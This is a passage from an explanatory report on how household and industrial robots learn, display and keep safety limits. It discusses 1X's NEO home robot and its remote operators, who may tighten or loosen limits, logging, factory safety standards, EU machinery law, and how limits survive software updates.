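Suppose the laptop is in one of those places on 80 percent of the robot's trips and somewhere new on the other 20 percent. The test gives a bound of 5 percent for the familiar places and no information about the new ones, where the robot might break the limit every time. The highest overall rate consistent with the test is

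0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100% = 24%.

Robots can fail this abruptly. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) reports on two control programs that performed well in the arrangements used for training but failed every attempt at all five tested tasks when the researchers swapped the positions of two objects. Those failures concerned tasks rather than safety limits, and a filter that measures the distance to the laptop should cope better with a new arrangement. But the filter still depends on the robot recognizing the laptop, and a test in familiar places cannot show whether the robot will recognize it elsewhere.

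A tester needs two sets of trials. The first set consists of deliberate attempts to make the robot break the limit, which are best for finding faults. These trials are harder than normal use, so they do not measure how often violations will happen in practice. The second set estimates that rate by drawing tasks, objects and positions at random from everything the robot is likely to encounter, including arrangements nobody taught.

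### Showing what the robot has learned

A person can correct a wrong limit sooner if the robot shows them what it has learned. The robot can draw the boundary, rehearse a motion or state the rule in words, but each of these can hide a different mistake.

A display can show where the robot will not go, for example by shading a zone around the laptop in an augmented-reality view. However, a learned limit may depend on more than position. The quadcopter's suspect region in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* has nine dimensions, three each for position, angle and velocity. To draw it in three dimensions, the researchers fixed the angle and velocity at the values from each recorded failure. A similar drawing of the mug's limit might be correct for a slow, upright mug but wrong for a fast or tilted one. The display should let people change the speed, tilt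 and object and see how the boundary moves. It should also mark the taught limit and the added margin separately, so nobody mistakes the margin for an error and removes it.

A rehearsed motion, like the drive around the no-go area in Hudspeth and colleagues' study, tests the whole system but does not always increase people's trust. It can also mislead them, because a robot that has learned no limit may still pass well clear of the laptop if that route is convenient. A rehearsal is more informative if the robot carries an empty mug straight toward the laptop, stops at the boundary and repeats this from several sides.

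A plain statement, such as "keep hot drinks 15 centimeters from laptops", is the easiest display to understand and can express a condition that a drawing would leave out. But the words may have little connection to the robot's motion. *Colosseum V2* (2026), which presents a set of robot tests, reports that rewording the instructions changed one control program's success rate by less than 1 percent, and that even random words made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that the program ignores language altogether. In *Leap-VLA* (2026), a robot coped with a reworded instruction, but when it failed at a changed task, it had typically gone back to the task it was trained on. A robot that repeats its owner's rule has therefore not shown that it will follow the rule. The software should generate the statement from the limit that the filter actually checks.

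Even an accurate statement of a limit can leave unclear which objects the robot applies it to. "Laptop" may not include a tablet with a keyboard, and "hot drinks" may mean any mug or only one that steams. Setting a limit with a picture has a similar problem, because the picture does not show which of its details the robot is using. The statement should therefore list the objects the rule covers, the distance with and without the margin, and the situations tested. For example, it might read, "Mugs and glasses stay 15 centimeters from laptops, including a 5-centimeter margin. We tested this from eight directions with two laptops, but not with tablets."

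## Oversight of household and industrial robots

A safety limit that has passed every test can fail later if a guest asks the robot to ignore it, a remote operator steers past it, or the manufacturer replaces the software that enforced it. Factories have standards and laws for situations like these, but in homes most of the rules so far come from manufacturers' apps and terms of sale.

### What 1X has promised for NEO

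NEO is a humanoid home robot that the Californian company 1X put on pre-order in October 2025. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) gives its price as $20,000, or $499 a month, and its weight as 30 kilograms, and says it can lift more than twice its weight. Owners give NEO a list of chores, and if it doesn't know how to do one, they can book a 1X employee to guide it by remote control. These operators wear virtual-reality headsets, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, and BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that they work from the company's headquarters and can see and hear the home through the robot. Any limits an owner sets therefore have to apply to the operators as well as to the robot's software.

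According to news reports, 1X has promised that owners will be able to set no-go areas, decide when an operator may take over, and have people's faces or figures blurred in the operator's view. The launch announcement by Jang and colleagues covers the booked operator sessions but not the no-go areas or blurring.

The reports also differ on what a no-go area will do. *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* (Oitzman, 2025) describes it as a place the robot will never go, while Ynetnews' *NEO* describes it as a place the robot may not enter under remote control. Under the narrower version, an operator could not steer NEO into a bedroom, but the robot might still enter by itself with its cameras on, so a family that wants to protect a sleeping baby needs the broader version.

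By December 2026, customers had only been promised these controls. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), published in April, announced full-scale production in Hayward, California, but the first robots were going to the company's own staff for development and home testing. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called NEO "upcoming" on November 3. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026), updated on November 30, lists no confirmed customer delivery. There is therefore no independent evidence of how well the controls work in an ordinary home.

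1X has also made few binding commitments to buyers so far. Under its *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), a pre-order is a place on a waiting list with no delivery date, and product descriptions are not a warranty. Customers will receive separate terms of sale when they buy the robot. They should check whether those terms include the no-go areas and whether the areas apply to operators, the robot's own software or both.

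1X has set some limits itself. Road to VR reports that the company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the *Wall Street Journal* that NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things. NEO therefore wouldn't carry a mug of hot tea at all. This is safer than any distance from the laptop that a household could teach it to keep, but it also means the household can't have NEO bring the tea.

### Consent, blurring and who is in control

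Consent to a remote session settles who may control the robot and when, but not what they may do with it. For example, an owner might agree to a session from 2 to 4 p.m. expecting the house to be empty, but a child could come home at 3. A sensible system would pause the session when someone unexpected appears and let anyone in the room stop the robot.

It is also unclear how much owners can refuse. The Jerusalem Post reports that early buyers must agree to let operators see inside their homes so that 1X can collect training data, although owners can block any particular takeover. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes a statement that owners can always opt out of helping to improve NEO. Both could be true if the opt-out covers only the use of recordings for training.

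Børnich describes privacy as a scale on which owners who share more data get a more useful robot. That may be reasonable for recordings, but owners shouldn't have to open up a no-go area to get better laundry folding. The app should therefore keep permission to share recordings separate from safety constraints. The default settings are important because 1X has a commercial reason to want more footage.

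Blurring can conflict with safety, because an operator who can't see a child at all may swing the robot's arm into them. The operator's view should therefore hide the child's identity but keep their outline and position, while the robot's safety filter uses the unblurred images.

People in the home also need to know whether software or a person is moving the robot. OODA Loop's *1X NEO* notes that 1X has not specified which functions will be autonomous at launch. Crowe (2025) argues in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid* that the company must be open about when someone is controlling a robot remotely. This matters for teaching as well as privacy. If someone pushes NEO's arm away from a laptop during a remote session, they are correcting the operator. The robot would be wrong to treat the push as a correction of its own plan, but it could still learn from it that the person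 wants the laptop left alone.

### A home robot already on sale

Roborock's Saros Z70, a robot vacuum with a folding arm, went on sale in 2025. Its owner can draw no-go areas on a floor plan in an app, a kind of control that 1X has promised for NEO and that is already common in simpler robots. The Z70's arm lifts at most about 300 grams, enough for a sock but not for most full mugs. This limit prevents much of the harm that a stronger robot would need safety constraints to prevent.

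NEO can reach tables, open doors and lift more than 60 kilograms, so no-go areas on a floor plan protect against much less of the harm it could do.

### Who may tighten a limit and who may loosen it

Nobody appears to have tested how a household should share authority over a robot's limits. What follows is an argument from how limits combine.

A robot with several limits may do only what all of them permit. Suppose the manufacturer requires mugs to stay at least 10 centimeters from a laptop, the owner teaches 15, and a guest with an expensive laptop teaches 30. The robot must then keep mugs at least 30 centimeters away. When the guest leaves and their limit expires, the minimum goes back to 15. The owner can reduce it to 10, but nobody in the house can reduce it further.

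Many people should be able to tighten a robot's safety limits, but only a few should be able to loosen them. A guest who adds a limit by mistake usually makes the robot less useful but no more dangerous, whereas somebody may get burned if the guest removes one by mistake.

| Person | Stop the robot | Tighten a limit | Loosen a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Yes | Yes | Yes, down to the manufacturer's minimum |
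| Child | Yes | Yes, until an adult reviews it | No |
| Guest | Yes | Yes, until they leave | Only their own limits |
| Remote operator | Yes | Yes, for the session | No |
| Manufacturer | Yes, in an emergency | Yes, with notice to the owner | Its own limits after new tests, the owner's only with consent |

The robot has to store each limit separately for this to work. If it kept only the strictest distance, the guest's 30 centimeters would overwrite the owner's 15, and the robot could not return to 15 when the guest left.

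Tightening a limit can cause harm. For example, a child could close off a bedroom as a joke and keep the robot from bringing medicine to someone who can't walk. A new no-go area could also surround the robot or block its only way to back away from a person. Before accepting a new limit, the software should check that the robot can still move to safety, and warn the owner if the limit blocks a scheduled job. An abrupt stop can also cause harm, so "stop" should mean the safest available stop.

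Some changes tighten a limit in one place and loosen it in another. If someone moves a no-go area 20 centimeters to the left, the robot can now enter a previously forbidden strip on the right. The software should treat this as adding a new area, which anyone may do, and deleting the old one, which needs the owner's approval. Changing a label from "hot drinks" to "mugs" has the same problem, because the limit no longer covers a glass of hot tea.

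With physical guidance, it is especially hard to check whether the person is authorized, because a force sensor can't distinguish an owner's hand from a child's. In the method that Xie and colleagues developed, a push toward the laptop permanently rules out larger minimum distances, so a child playing with the arm could loosen the limit without knowing it. It would be safer if the robot immediately accepted pushes that tighten a limit, but waited for the owner to confirm in the app before loosening one. A voice command to loosen a limit should need the same confirmation, since a robot may mistake one person's voice for another's.

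Remote operators need specific restrictions because they can do a lot with the robot but know little about the household. They can't feel what the robot is touching, and they may not know why a room such as the study is off limits. If an operator can't finish a chore without crossing a limit, they should ask the owner or leave the chore undone. The software also should not treat an operator's use of a route as evidence that it is permitted. Otherwise, recordings of takeovers could gradually loosen limits that the operator had no authority to change.

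TechRadar quotes a Reddit user who worries that police with a warrant could order an operator to search a home through NEO. A no-go area would offer little protection if 1X could switch it off remotely. It would offer more if only the owner's device could unlock it, though the law might still require the company to change its software.

### What a log should record

When a robot breaks a limit, its owner needs to find out whether somebody changed the limit, the robot misjudged the situation, or the filter failed. For each change, a useful log would record:

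- the time, the person's role and how the robot identified them
- the channel, and the original signal, such as the direction and force of a push
- the limit before and after the change, with any safety margin listed separately
- the objects and conditions the limit covers, and when it expires
- the versions of the software, the map and the robot's hardware
- the tests that followed, including failures

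It should also record when the filter altered a command, and whether that command came from the robot's own software or from an operator. If the filter has to correct operators' commands near the study door every week, the owner may want to talk to the company. If it hasn't intervened near the laptop in a year, either the robot rarely goes near the laptop or the filter isn't recognizing it.

Keeping a recording of the original signal is useful because inference methods improve. Suppose a robot learned a distance of 26 centimeters from a late push, and a later version of its software can correct for reaction time. The new software could use the recording to propose a larger distance without anyone pushing the robot again. If it proposed a smaller distance, the owner would have to approve it.

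A log like this can also reveal a lot about a family, such as when the bedroom door is usually closed. The robot could keep most of the log on the device, store positions and forces instead of video where possible, and let the owner see who has read it. People should not be able to delete entries about their own changes, because an investigation would need those entries most.

### Protective functions in factories

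Factories separate teaching a robot from protecting people near it. Someone who guides an industrial arm by hand normally holds an enabling device, a three-position switch that lets the arm move only while it is held in the middle position. The arm stops if the person lets go or squeezes harder, because a frightened person may do either. The arm must also be still before hand-guiding begins, and its speed stays limited throughout.

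Letting go of an enabling device stops the robot, but research systems don't always work this way. In Johannsmeier and Narang's study, the operator held down a button to pause the robot's own control, and letting go returned control to the robot. Anyone who works with both kinds of device needs to know the difference, since people may let go when something goes wrong.

An emergency stop overrides every other command. Depending on the machine, it cuts power to the motors immediately or after braking. Resetting the button must not restart the robot; somebody has to give a separate command. A home robot could follow the same rule by letting anyone stop it but only an adult restart it.

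Speed and separation monitoring requires a robot to keep a distance from people of at least

person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + allowance.

The reaction time is how long the system takes to detect a person and begin braking. The allowance covers measurement errors and how far a person could reach before the sensor detects them. If the system does not measure a person's speed, designers usually assume 1.6 meters per second, a brisk walk.

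Suppose a robot moves at 1 meter per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and needs another 0.3 seconds and 15 centimeters to stop. With an allowance of 20 centimeters, the distance is

1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 meters.

If a worker teaches this robot to stay 1.5 meters from people, it can keep that distance. If the worker teaches it to stay 50 centimeters away, the protective function must still stop it at 1.09 meters, because the robot needs the same distance to brake even if the worker is comfortable with it coming closer.

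### What the standards and EU law require

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its current edition, published in February 2025, replaced one from 2011. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the tool, the workpiece and the surrounding space. The standard excludes consumer products, so it doesn't cover home robots.

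Under this standard, designers specify what each safety function must do and how reliable it must be, then validate it before use. A function that keeps changing as it learns fits poorly with that process, because it may come to differ from the version that passed. Designers can still use a person's input to set up a safety function. With robot arms from the Danish company Universal Robots, a person can teach a plane by moving the arm, and an integrator can then copy that plane into the safety settings as a boundary. A password protects those settings, and the screen shows a checksum, a short code that changes whenever the settings do. The taught plane becomes a protective limit only after an authorized person adds it to the settings, and that person still has to validate it.

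Cutting the power to a walking humanoid can make it fall on someone. ISO 25785-1, a planned standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, was a working draft in 2025, so manufacturers couldn't yet certify robots to it. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Agility Robotics reports that its humanoid Digit has already operated for more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. Because the standard is for industrial robots, it would not cover what a home robot like NEO should do when someone presses stop.

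The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from January 20, 2027. The manufacturer's risk assessment must set the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. An independent body must assess any machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" that provides a safety function. It is less clear whether this requirement covers a model that a company trains beforehand and then freezes.

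The Regulation also requires manufacturers to make it possible to keep records of interventions and of new versions of safety software for five years. Data on the decisions of software-based safety systems must remain available for one year. These records are meant to show authorities that the machine complies, so a worker could not necessarily use them to find out who changed a taught limit or why.

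The Regulation may not cover some home robots, because it excludes household appliances for domestic use that come under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A home robot with Wi-Fi might qualify, although a 30-kilogram humanoid is not a typical appliance. The question will matter soon for NEO, since Jang and colleagues plan to expand beyond the United States from 2027.

In a factory, a limit taught by a worker can add to a certified protective function but cannot replace it without new validation. For example, a worker may teach an arm to avoid a shelf of glass, but may not teach it that nobody walks behind the shelf and then switch off the scanner there. Added limits also need checking, because an arm that avoids the shelf may swing through a walkway instead. A business can take on the manufacturer's legal duties if it changes a machine in a way the manufacturer did not plan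 and the change creates a serious new risk.

### When the robot's software or body changes

The software and hardware of home robots will probably change often. Jang and colleagues write that NEO will gain abilities with every software update. 1X reports that its first NEO took a year to go from a computer design to walking, while the latest version took a month. A family that teaches its robot a limit this year may have different software next month and a different robot in a few years.

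Whether the limit survives a change of model depends largely on where the robot stores it. If the company trains the limit into the large model that turns images and instructions into motion, a new model may not contain it. If the robot keeps the limit as a sentence that the model reads before each task, the sentence will remain, but the model may barely respond to its wording, as in *Colosseum V2*. A limit in a separate safety filter does not depend on the model following it.

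The table follows from how these arrangements work. No long-term study of taught limits in homes has yet tested it.

| What changes | Limit trained into the control model | Limit stored in a separate filter |
|---|---|---|
| The control model | May weaken or disappear | Stays, but the robot may approach it in new ways |
| The task | May lose out to other goals | Stays |
| The object recognizer | May stop applying to some objects | Distance stays, but the robot may miss the laptop |
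| The floor plan | May no longer match the room | Needs realigning with the new plan |
| The robot's body | Usually needs new training or tests | Distance stays, but shape and braking need new settings |

Ma and colleagues trained their robot only on safe demonstrations, and it still did not stay within its limits. This supports enforcing limits separately from learned behavior. A new model trained on the same safe examples could do better or worse, and the household could not easily tell which.

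A rule such as "mugs stay 15 centimeters from laptops" can work on another robot because it describes the objects, while "the elbow joint stays below 80 degrees" may mean nothing on an arm with different joints. Even the mug rule needs its safety barrier retuned for the new arm. The barrier's gain sets how fast the arm may approach the limit from a given distance, and an arm that takes twice as long to respond can use only half the gain. With 20 centimeters left before the limit, an arm with a time constant of 0.2 seconds may approach at 25 centimeters per second, but one with a time constant of 0.4 seconds may approach at only 12.5. Copying the faster arm's gain to the slower one could make the mug cross the limit.

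A separate filter can still fail, because it usually relies on a learned model to recognize objects such as a laptop. An update to that model can break the limit even if the filter is unchanged. Other limits are hard to express as distances or angles. "Don't give the baby anything small enough to choke on" requires the robot to judge both the object and the child. The robot's large model may be best suited to make those judgements, but the rule can still sit outside it. The model would estimate the object's size and who is nearby, and the filter would block the handover if it looked unsafe or the estimates were uncertain.

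The saved log makes it possible to check an update before installing it. For example, the new recognizer could be run on recorded images of the laptop in the home. If it detected the laptop in all 40 independent images, the household could be 95 percent confident that it would miss the laptop less than about 7 percent of the time in similar scenes. That assurance is too weak for a limit that protects a child, so the manufacturer would need far more data and new physical tests.

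Updates can also cause many failures at once. If 10,000 households have each taught their robot five limits, an update that breaks 1 percent of those limits breaks 500. Releasing the update to a few households first would reduce the damage, as long as they report violations and the company can restore the old version. Each robot should keep the old version, or avoid the tasks its household's limits affect, until it has checked those limits against the new software.
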